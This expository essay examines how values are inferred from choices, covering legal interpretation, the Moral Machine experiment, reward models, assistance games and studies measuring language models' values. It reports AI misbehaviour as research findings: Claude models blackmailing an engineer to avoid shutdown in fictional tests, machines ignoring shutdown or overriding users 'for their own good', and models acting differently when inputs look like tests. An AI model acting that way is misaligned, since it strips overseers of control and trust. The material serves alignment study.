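The same thing can happen when people vote about values. Suppose three residents of a town are voting on whether to raise local taxes for a flood barrier. Anne thinks the barrier would work and that safety from floods is worth the tax. Bob thinks it would work but isn't worth the tax. Carla thinks safety is worth the tax but that this barrier wouldn't work. The town votes the barrier down by two to one. An observer might infer that the town doesn't value safety enough to pay for it, or that it doubts the barrier would work, but two of the three residents would disagree with each conclusion.

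### Dworkin on fit and justification

Judges have to decide the next case even when past decisions don't fit together perfectly. Dworkin's *Law's Empire* (1986) describes how they should find principles in those decisions. He compares a judge to a novelist writing one chapter of a book that other people began. The novelist has to continue the story and should make the book as good as it can be.

A principle therefore has to pass two tests. It must *fit*, meaning it accounts for most of the past decisions, though the judge can treat a few as mistakes. If several principles fit well enough, the judge must choose the one that gives the best *justification*, meaning the one that makes the decisions most morally defensible.

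Dworkin illustrates this with an English case. Mrs McLoughlin was at home when a careless driver injured her husband and children. About two hours later she saw her family at the hospital, learned that one of her daughters had died, and suffered severe shock. English courts had awarded damages to people who suffered shock at the scene of an accident, or soon after it, but not to anyone in quite her position.

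Fit rules out the principle that people can claim only for physical injuries, since courts had already allowed claims for other injuries. Two other principles fit much better. Under the first, careless people must pay for any injury, physical or emotional, that they could reasonably have foreseen. The second makes an exception when the cost would be ruinous and out of all proportion to their fault. If no court has yet faced a claim that large, a judge can't use the earlier decisions to choose between the two, and has to ask whether it is fairer for a careless driver to bear an enormous loss or for the victims to bear some of it themselves.

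This second test is openly evaluative. Two judges who agree on every past decision can reach different principles because one of them cares more about victims, and Dworkin regards that as part of judging. The judge resembles Lewis's interpreter, who had to rely on his own view of what Karl ought to want. But Lewis was trying to work out what Karl did want, whereas Dworkin's judge is also deciding how to treat Mrs McLoughlin. The judge's principle may be a good basis for a verdict even if the community did not already hold it.

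Applying the test of fit also requires judgment about how many past decisions a principle may contradict and which decisions matter most. Dworkin accepts that judges will rely on their political convictions here too. Members of the critical legal studies movement went further, arguing that the law is a patchwork left by opposing political groups that each won some battles. If so, no principle would fit very much of it. Dworkin replied that principles can compete without contradicting each other. A legal system can have one principle about helping victims and another about avoiding ruinous costs, and judges can work out which takes priority in each kind of case. That reply is reasonable when the compromise is between two principles, but it wouldn't help with a statute that treats women differently according to their year of birth.

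### Forty million votes on driverless cars

When past decisions don't offer guidance, we could put new cases to the public. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, did this with dilemmas about a driverless car whose brakes had failed. Visitors to a website chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve, which determined who would die. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

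The victims differed in age, sex, fitness, social status, number and species, in whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and in whether they were crossing legally. The website varied these features together, so the researchers could estimate how much each affected the choices. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones.

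The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries and stronger in a group that included much of Latin America. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

It is much less clear that these votes reveal public values. Few drivers have to choose which of two groups to kill, and those who do can't be certain who will die. Rawls wanted verdicts on familiar problems, whereas visitors to the website were probably deciding on the spot, with nothing at stake. They had also chosen to take part, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college.

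The website also made visitors pick a side, so someone who thought age should make no difference could show this only by balancing their choices over several dilemmas. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people choose to have the car treat both groups equally, most did. Their finding, published in 2020, is strong evidence against reading the votes as support for a policy of saving the young first. It also fits the rules of a German government commission on automated driving, which prohibit any distinction by age or sex.

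The German commission was much less decisive about other conflicts. Its guidelines imply that software shouldn't always save the driver at other people's expense, but its explanation adds that the driver's well-being can't come last. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) proposes using public votes to help settle such questions. Experts would first decide which features of a case people may consider. Researchers would then present the conflicts to the public as short dilemmas, and a program would look for rules that fit the majority's answers, much as the Andersons' earlier program did with ethicists' verdicts on patients.

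They tried the method on 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, using about 15,500 answers from some 1,200 people. In one, the car will kill two men crossing legally unless it swerves and kills a woman crossing illegally. The dilemmas varied the number and sex of the people on each side and whether they were adults or children, but one side was always crossing legally and the other illegally. In all 16, the majority spared those crossing legally, even when that meant killing two people to save one. Awad and colleagues summarise the policy as "spare the legal over the illegal".

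This summary depends on which dilemmas the researchers chose. In the full experiment, the number of lives had a larger effect than legality, but one side could have up to four more people than the other. In the 16 dilemmas, it was always two against one. The majority might well have changed sides if saving one law-abiding pedestrian had meant killing five who were breaking the law, and the rule would then have needed an exception. The program's formal version of the rule also contains conditions about sex and age, although legality alone would have matched every majority. A car programmed with that version would follow conditions that the votes gave no reason to include.

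Awad and colleagues suggest that the policy could help with the German commission's problem by supporting a decision to spare the driver when the pedestrians are crossing illegally. But the people at risk in all 16 dilemmas were pedestrians, so the votes don't show what the public thinks about drivers.

They don't want the public to decide everything, because a majority could vote to put a minority at risk. They would use public votes mainly to break ties when experts can't agree, and they recommend a nationally representative sample. They acknowledge that the experts' choice of features may be biased and can greatly affect the result.

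Even with a better sample, the inferred rule might not be one that anyone holds. Suppose three people vote on three dilemmas, each of which sets one person crossing legally against two crossing illegally. Each voter spares the law-abiding pedestrian in two dilemmas and the larger group in the third. Their exceptions fall in different dilemmas, perhaps because one voter is moved by children, another by women and the third by old people. The majority therefore spares the law-abiding pedestrian every time. The rule "Spare the legal over the illegal" would fit all three results, but all three voters would reject it.

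## Specifying values for AI systems from human choices

Most developers of *language models*, programs that write text in reply to text, train them partly on the choices of many people. How AI developers use these choices matters because a majority can vote for a rule that every voter would reject.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of documents. This teaches it how people write, but not which answers they would find helpful. To teach it that, developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many of these choices to train a second program, called a *reward model*, to score answers so that the scores predict which ones people pick. They then train the language model by trial and error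 to write answers that score highly.

The reward model uses the softmax rule with scores in place of utilities, which machine-learning researchers usually call the Bradley-Terry model. An answer that scores 2 points more than its rival should be picked 88% of the time. The developers usually fit one set of scores to everybody's picks, which hides disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer blunt comments on their essays and 40% prefer gentle ones. The best-fitting scores put blunt comments 0.41 points ahead, and a language model that learns to maximize its score will be blunt with everyone.

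A reward model can also give credit to the wrong feature. Suppose people compare answers to factual questions and care only about whether an answer is correct. In every pair, one answer is correct and the other is wrong, and the correct one is 100 words longer because it explains more. People pick the correct answer 88% of the time. If the reward model gives *c* points for being correct and *l* points for each extra 100 words, the picks show only that

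*c* + *l* = 2.

The reward model could give all the credit to correctness or all of it to length. Many fitting methods favour small weights, which here means giving 1 point for correctness and 1 point for every 100 extra words. A wrong answer that is 300 words longer than a correct one then gains 3 points for length and loses 1 for its mistake, so the reward model predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. Training the language model on these scores makes the problem worse, because correctness can add only 1 point while length can always add more, so the model learns to pad its answers.

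The developers could fix this by adding pairs in which the correct answer is shorter, but only if they suspected that length was the problem. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that two options may differ in thousands of ways, and that the standard model treats every difference as an equally plausible reason for the choice. When a student picks Brown University over Penn State, we assume that she likes small classes, but under the standard model it is just as plausible that she likes names near the start of the alphabet.

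### The Deep Value Benchmark

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models pick up a value or a surface feature when the two always go together. In their example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. A good assistant would recommend any doctor who explains things well, rather than recommending only family doctors.

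In the test, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always pick an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model then has to predict which tool the user would pick if the writing styles were swapped, so that the tool that avoids harm writes informally and the fair one writes formally. The values come from Ross's list of duties and Schwartz's list of basic values. The researchers used pairs of surface features that human raters considered shallow and about equally attractive.

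Nine models each answered about 12,000 such questions. On average, they predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time. In a follow-up, the researchers also told the models to go by the user's underlying value.

| Model | Rate of following the value | Rate when told to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% |
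| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% |

Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Showing a model 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, which is expected because every extra choice fitted both explanations. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the surface features. Rates also varied with the value, from 51% when the user favoured tradition to well below 30% when the user favoured loyalty to others.

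A low rate isn't a mistake in logic, since a user who always picks formal tools may just like formal writing. The benchmark measures what a model assumes when the user's choices have more than one explanation, and it doesn't show that people would assume anything different. In one check, Ashkinaze and colleagues told participants which value the user held, and the participants predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time. But the models also did well when they were given the values that the options represented. They had difficulty inferring the user's value from the choices, which participants in that check didn't have to do.

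The test also put examples in a prompt instead of training the models on them, and real values and styles seldom correlate perfectly. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025. There seem to be no published results for newer models, so the rates may well be out of date.

### What preferences leave out

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

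Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this general approach *preferentist*. It assumes that people roughly maximise a single score and that doing so is the standard of rationality for both people and machines. An AI system is then aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences, and with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference leaves out the meaning of the value behind it. Suppose Ana and Ben both pick a gentle comment on a poem over a harsh one, Ana because she thinks it is kinder and Ben because he thinks it is more accurate. A reward model learns the same thing from both picks. But if the next poem is terrible and its author is about to spend her savings on publishing it, Ben will want her to hear the truth, and Ana will have to think about what kindness requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to learn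 what words like "kind" mean and how people use them as reasons, instead of learning only the resulting rankings.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose that AI systems should instead follow norms that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated. A pupil who compares two maths tutors may prefer the one that gives him the answers, but a tutor's job is to teach him. Comparisons could still help if developers asked which reply taught better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods mix up such judgements with what people happen to want overall.

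The proposal works well for tutors, whose role people broadly understand. A general-purpose assistant has no settled role, and people disagree about whether a good assistant would help someone write a cruel letter to his sister. Negotiating norms would make that disagreement explicit but might not resolve it.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI system could follow, and they can lead to quite different actions. Suppose Leila tells her assistant to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday.

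| What the assistant follows | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Book the cheapest flight that leaves on Friday, though it has two changes and arrives on Sunday |
| Her intentions | Book a cheap direct flight |
| Her revealed preferences | Pay extra for an aisle seat, as she usually does |
| Her informed preferences | Book for Monday, because the friend she is visiting is away until then |
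| Her interests | Suggest the train, because she has an ear infection |
| Values | Remind her that she promised to look after her father that weekend |

Gabriel sees problems with each of the first five. He criticises revealed preferences partly because people adapt to what they have. A woman who has never been able to afford a holiday may stop wanting one, and a system that learned from her choices would never offer her one. More information would not necessarily help with preferences that harm other people, since a fully informed person can still be malicious.

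He therefore favours principles that can combine respect for what a person wants with limits on harm. He wants fair principles for AI that people could accept for different reasons. A Catholic and an atheist, for instance, might both accept a rule against helping torturers but support it with different arguments. He doesn't want developers to look for the true moral theory and build it in, because reasonable people would reject whichever one they chose.

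### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that principles, reward models and utility functions, however carefully chosen, become inadequate if developers fix them in advance and the system grows more capable and independent. The argument combines three problems. First, as Hume pointed out, facts about what people choose don't establish what anyone ought to do. Second, values such as liberty and mercy may have no common measure, as with Hana's two careers. Third, AI systems change the world, so the words people used to state their values no longer fit it.

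Spizzirri uses consent to illustrate the third problem. Developers might train an assistant to get a user's approval before doing anything important. If the assistant later becomes a trusted companion, the user may approve things she would have refused from a stranger. She has still approved them, but we may doubt that she decided freely, and the original rule didn't distinguish approval from a free decision.

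According to Spizzirri, the usual remedies undermine one another. Developers could keep separate scores for liberty and mercy, but the two must still be traded off when the system acts, and records of people's choices can't establish how that ought to be done. The meaning of each score may also have changed by then. Regular retraining helps, but the system still works towards a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri would prefer a system that forms and revises its values through continuing interaction with people, but admits that nobody knows whether such a system is possible.

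The argument about changing concepts is persuasive, but the other two prove less. Hume's point means that developers need a moral premise as well as data, and they can state one openly. The lack of a common measure rules out a complete ranking, but people act without one, as Hana will when she chooses a career. A system that kept revising its values could also get worse. If its users rewarded flattery, it might come to treat flattery as kindness. With a fixed document, critics can at least quote the text.

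### A machine that is unsure what people want

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, who helped introduce inverse reinforcement learning, proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should learn about them from what people do. Researchers model this as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine both score points according to the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are.

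A small example shows why such a machine would defer. Maria's assistant could cancel her dinner and accept an overtime shift for her. It thinks this is equally likely to be worth 100 pounds to her or to cost her the equivalent of 60. If it goes ahead, she gains 20 pounds on average. If it leaves everything alone, she gains nothing. If it proposes the change and lets her refuse, she will accept when the change is good for her and refuse when it is bad, so on average she gains

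½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50.

The assistant therefore does best by asking her. By the same reasoning, it would let her switch it off, because her decision to do so would be evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

Critics reply that the machine defers only while it is uncertain. If the assistant becomes sure that the shift is worth 100 pounds to Maria, it gains nothing by asking her, and even a small inconvenience in asking would make it go ahead. This does no harm if the assistant is right, but if it is wrong, Maria loses her veto when she needs it. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors in such a machine's model of people could lead it to ignore an instruction to shut down.

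The calculation also assumes that Maria knows what is good for her. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *q*, whether the change is good or bad. Asking is then worth 50 − 80*q* pounds. If *q* is above 0.375, this is less than the 20 pounds from going ahead without asking. An assistant that thought Maria made mistakes that often would therefore go ahead without asking her, for her own good. Its estimate of *q* is an assumption about her planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved can't be inferred from her behaviour alone.

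Spizzirri grants that Russell's approach is an improvement, but objects that the machine is uncertain only about which utility function a person has, not whether she has one. Russell's supporters could reply that the machine might also consider incomplete rankings. That seems possible, but the argument for asking Maria rested on comparing 50 pounds with 20, and it would need another basis if her options weren't comparable.

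### From comparisons to written principles

Another approach is to put the values into words, so that people can read and object to them. In *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write down principles and a language model criticises and revises its own answers to fit them. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which Arduin Findeis and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts with people's comparisons and infers principles that would explain them.

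A language model reads each comparison and generates principles that might explain the pick, such as "choose the answer that admits uncertainty". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group and tests how well each of these predicts the picks. The best predictors form a short constitution. Another language model then follows that constitution, and the researchers count how many of the original picks it reproduces.

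In the earlier example about length, "choose the correct answer" and "choose the longer answer" would each reproduce 88% of the picks, so the method couldn't determine which principle people had followed. But anyone who read the list would see the second principle and could cross it out, which is much harder to do with a weight inside a reward model.

Wojtowicz and colleagues let the people who made the choices make the corrections. Their program prompts a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into a few dimensions. For moral dilemmas, this produced ten dimensions, including privacy, social harmony and respect for tradition. The program then estimates how much each person cares about each dimension and ignores other differences between the options.

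They tested this on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, with 20 choices each. Using the ten dimensions improved predictions of a person's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten arbitrary dimensions. Some participants also saw what the program had inferred from each choice and could correct it. For dilemmas, letting people accept or remove each inference added another 4.5 percentage points, while letting them choose a level from a five-point scale added 2.3. For films, the scale added 2.6 percentage points, but accepting or removing inferences did not improve predictions.

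In every version, people preferred the summaries that used their corrections, even in the one where the corrections hadn't improved the predictions. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that a summary is accurate. The choice-blindness experiments also showed that people can readily defend an account of themselves that someone else gives them.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start with a list of named values rather than discovering them. Their method learns what each value means in a particular setting and how much weight each person gives it. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through Shanghai. The meanings of the values were especially hard to learn in the firefighter test. In the driver test, the weights were hard to learn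 because the values were correlated. If the quickest road is usually also the cheapest, for example, a driver's route doesn't show whether she cares about time or money.

### Asking people which values guide them

In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed asking people about their values directly. A chatbot showed each participant a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asked what an AI system should take into account when replying. It asked follow-up questions to get past slogans, then summarized the participant's value in a "values card" listing what a person with that value would pay attention to.

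Participants then compared other people's cards by reading about someone who had moved from one value to another in that kind of situation and judging whether the person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a *moral graph*, in which each card is a point and each arrow leads from one value to another that people consider wiser. An AI system would look up its kind of situation and follow the value the arrows lead to.

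The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. About 89% of participants felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

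That is impressive agreement on such a subject, but it may depend on how general the cards are. Supporters and opponents of abortion could agree that the assistant should help the girl think about what matters most to her, but they might still disagree over whether it should give her the address of a clinic. Comparing real replies would show how far the agreement extends.

### Writing values down with reasons

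If a choice can fit several values, developers could try training the model on the reason for the choice as well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In fictional tests, these models had sometimes behaved very badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of a set of such tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenes in which the assistant resisted temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then used extra instructions to generate responses in which the assistant still resisted temptation in every scene, but also tended to explain why by discussing its ethics and values. Training on these responses, with the instructions removed, reduced the rate to about 3%.

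The researchers got an even better result by training on scenes that looked nothing like the tests. In these scenes, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and asked Claude for advice. Claude's replies followed its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how it should behave and why. Training on three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Getting the same result with scenes resembling the tests took about 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit.

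It is less certain that the reasons made the difference. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each reply. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19%, but the rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the explanation. A cleaner test would keep the advice the same and change only the reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, however, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did about as well on realistic tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so their findings don't contradict each other, but a method that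 works in one company's tests may not work elsewhere.

Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So a model that has learned to explain why blackmailing an engineer is wrong may still cheat when it writes code.

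Training on one value can also change others in unexpected ways. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained four openly available models on one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' choices when other values were at stake. Values with similar descriptions were hardly more likely to strengthen each other (the rank correlation was 0.05), so a value's meaning did not seem to carry over in training as it does for a human reader. The similarity of the models' internal activity as they applied each value was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A reader would be unlikely to guess this from the words "be empathetic",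 so developers who write values down still have to test how training on them changes a model.

### What people would want if they knew more

All these methods start from what people choose or say now. In his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should instead work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is actually in box B. If we give him box B, he gets what he would have asked for if he had known where the diamond was.

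Fred's case is easy because only one fact is missing and we already know what he wants. In other cases, what someone would want depends on how they learn the facts. Suppose one version of Fred learns about factory farming by visiting a farm and another by reading tables of food prices. The two might eventually know all the same facts and still disagree about whether to eat meat. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on wishes that agree, both within one person and between people, and nobody knows how many wishes would agree.

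Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove the result about planners and rewards, warns that different ways of inferring people's values may agree only because life is fairly predictable. We can infer values from what people choose, say, regret, or would conclude after careful reflection. Armstrong compares these methods to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature change together there, so any one of them is enough to identify the weather, but they would conflict on the first day of warm rain.

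People already know some of the exceptions. We don't take a defendant's word for his values in court, and we don't conclude from a scream in the cinema that someone dislikes horror films. But we make these exceptions by judgement, and nobody has written a complete set of rules for them that a machine could follow. A powerful AI system might also create situations that we have no practice in judging. Armstrong thinks we need a theory of what human values are before we can tell which method has gone wrong.

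Defenders of extrapolation can reply that wiser versions of ourselves would be better placed to develop that theory. Armstrong accepts that they could help but notes that we can already foresee ways their discussions could go wrong, such as through social pressure. If we would reject conclusions reached that way, then "our values" can't just mean whatever they conclude. Others suggest using several methods that fail in different ways, which would at least limit the damage from any one bad method.

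Suppose an AI system invents a drug that ends grief within an hour. Ingrid, whose husband has died, takes it every morning but says she would rather miss him. She doesn't regret taking it, but the drug also removes regret. When her AI assistant models what she would want if she were better informed, some versions of her keep taking the drug and others stop. Watching her for another year wouldn't tell the assistant which version to follow, and it has to decide whether to reorder the drug when the packet runs out.

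## Reading an AI system's values from its choices

Before anyone lets an assistant like Ingrid's reorder a drug, its developers need to know which values their training gave it. They can't learn this by rereading the principles they trained it on, so researchers study AI models much as our observer studied Maria, by setting up value conflicts and inferring the model's values from its choices.

In some ways a model is much easier to study than Maria, who can't repeat her third dinner and will remember it at the fourth. Researchers can give a model the same choice a thousand times, change a single word, and start each time with its memory blank. They can also check for influences unrelated to values, such as the order of the options. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between pairs of options, then reversed the order of each pair. About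 92.5% of the choices stayed the same.

Other models do worse on this check. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models. In one experiment, six favoured an option's position in the list so strongly that they would pick the option in that position (the first, for example) at least 76% of the time when nothing else separated the two. Answer length can also matter. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values inferred from models' short and long answers, and found that the two sets matched better on everyday dilemmas than on contentious public issues. A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

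### The costs behind a diagnosis

Hausman's point that nobody can infer preferences without information about beliefs holds for models too. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked for the models' beliefs separately. They used descriptions of patients who might have heart disease or diabetes, and of feverish children and crying babies.

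They asked a model how probable it was that the patient had a particular condition. Separately, they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. Then they looked for costs that would explain its decisions. If *p* is the model's probability, the expected costs are

diagnose: (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

rule out: *p* × cost of a missed illness

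defer: cost of deferring.

Suppose a missed illness carries four times the loss of a false alarm, and deferring carries half the loss of a false alarm. A model that minimises expected loss will rule the illness out when *p* is below 12.5%, diagnose it when *p* is above 50%, and defer in between. The researchers infer the losses from the decisions. Because the decisions are somewhat erratic, they use the softmax rule to find the losses that make those decisions most probable. This gives only the ratios between the losses, which are enough to predict a decision.

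The values inferred from a model's choices depend on the probabilities attributed to it. If a model that can't defer diagnoses an illness to which it assigns a 30% probability, it must be treating a missed illness as at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability it actually assigned was 60%, it could be treating a missed illness as the less serious mistake. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10% in the probabilities changed the median fitted ratios by at most 2.5%. Random errors tend to cancel out, however, so this result is less reassuring for a model that overstates every probability.

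To check consistency, they calculated the best decision in each case from the model's probability and the fitted costs, and counted how often the model had made it. They also asked each model what costs it would use and tested those costs the same way.

| Model | Decisions matched by the costs it reported | Decisions matched by the fitted costs | Matched by fitted costs when the prompt included the true probability |
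|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. In some of the medical areas, models also deferred almost every time, so assigning deferral almost no cost would match nearly all of those decisions but reveal little about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. Even so, the costs reported by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning predicted the wrong decision three times out of four.

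The fitted costs also changed, which complicates the encouraging results in the last column. Once the prompt included a probability, the models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Yamin and colleagues tried to predict how much the true probabilities would improve each model's decisions, assuming that its costs stayed the same. Their predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement, compared with 0.75 when they used the new costs. So information that should have affected only a model's beliefs also affected the values it seemed to have.

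When the models were also told how much worse to treat one kind of error than the other, their fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, though often too little or too far. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the ratios moved the wrong way in a quarter of the settings. A hospital that instructs a model to treat a missed heart condition as ten times worse than a false alarm would still have to check whether the model's decisions reflect that.

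### Conflicts in private life and at work

Chen and colleagues took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit forums, which covered careers, friendship, advice from men, and advice from women. The language model GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and two of the researchers approved 92% of a sample of 800 labels. Grouping similar values produced four broad ones. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose an option in every dilemma.

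In all three models, "Benevolence & Connection" won least often when it conflicted with the other values. "Exploration & Growth" won more often than "Security & Stability". Growth won more often in career advice than on the women's forum, while the reverse was true of security.

This pattern may come partly from the posts. People rarely ask strangers whether to keep a friend who treats them well. If most of the friends in these posts borrow money and never repay it, a sensible adviser would often side against connection too. Chen and colleagues compared the models with one another, not with human advisers, so we can't tell how unusual the models' choices were. They also acknowledge that one option can serve several values, as when somebody moves to a new city to start a better job and be near an ageing father.

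*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models work to do in 394 simulated software environments, rather than asking for a one-word choice about a post. Each of its 4,335 tasks set two values against each other without telling the model. For example, a task might be to brief a colleague on a customer as fast as possible, when the fastest way is to forward the customer's entire file. Psychologists checked the tasks, and another language model scored each step of the work for how well it served each value.

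The 14 models had much in common. On one list of 14 life values, every model ranked privacy in the bottom three, and ten ranked family loyalty first or second. But a model's scores and rankings changed when Dong and colleagues changed only its *harness*, the surrounding software that gives it tools and instructions. GPT-5.4 scored 4.08 for discomfort with ambiguity in one harness and 8.48 in another. Conformity rose from seventh place to second for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

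Dong and colleagues conclude that changing the harness can matter as much as switching to another family of models. Their comparison is unfair because it measures swings in single values against differences in models' average scores, and averages usually vary less. The models also differed widely on single values, with scores for scientific understanding ranging from 3.7 to 8.2. Still, a swing of more than four points within one model is large, and a developer who tests a model in one harness shouldn't expect the results to hold in another.

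The researchers also presented the same conflicts to four of the models as multiple-choice questions. The priorities in the models' answers differed sharply from those in their work.

### Stated values and chosen values

A multiple-choice answer is close to a statement, so this looks like Owen's problem again. With models, though, the results depend heavily on which answers the researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models in two ways. They asked the models which of two values mattered more in the abstract, and had them choose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas.

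When a model had to pick a side every time, the match between its two rankings varied greatly from one model to another. The match improved when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they stayed neutral so often that there were few choices left from which to rank their values.

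If an interviewer made Hana choose between nursing and cabinet-making, she would give an answer, and the interviewer could wrongly report it as her ranking. Forced answers like this may explain some of the gap between what models say and what they choose. The neutral answers are also hard to interpret, since a model may have learned to write "it depends" about anything controversial. Mahajan and colleagues then gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to its ranking, and with Claude models it made the match worse.

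Models are somewhat more accurate when they give reasons for particular choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software that differed on four features, such as a drug's safety and how well it works. They used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave each feature, and these weights correctly predicted 80% of the models' choices on new problems. When asked which feature had mattered most in a choice, the models named the one with the most influence according to the weights 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from naming a feature at random.

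The 61% probably understates how good the reasons were. Freedman and Toni looked for the feature that best supported the *predicted* choice, but a fifth of the predictions were wrong. In those cases, a model could name the matching feature only by justifying its choice with something that favoured the other option. If no model did that, the named feature matched in about 76% of the cases where the prediction was right. The stated reasons were informative, but a developer who treated them as a record of what drove the choice would often be mistaken.

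A model that chooses between two descriptions doesn't have to act on its choice, so Wang and colleagues made models carry out the tasks they picked. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like writing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. A model could have this tendency and still answer every question it receives honestly, so its developers would discover the tendency only by letting it choose.

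### When a test looks like a test

Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that developers may not know what a model aims at even if it passes every test they can think of. The argument depends on three assumptions: testers see the model in only a limited number of situations, the model can respond to cues that distinguish tests from ordinary use, and two possible sets of aims produce the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test result can show which of the two sets the model has.

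The proof is short because the last assumption comes close to stating the conclusion. The result is also less sweeping than the theorem about planners and rewards, whose observer already knew everything Maria would ever do. Santos-Grueiro's testers don't know everything the model would do, so the right further observations could help them.

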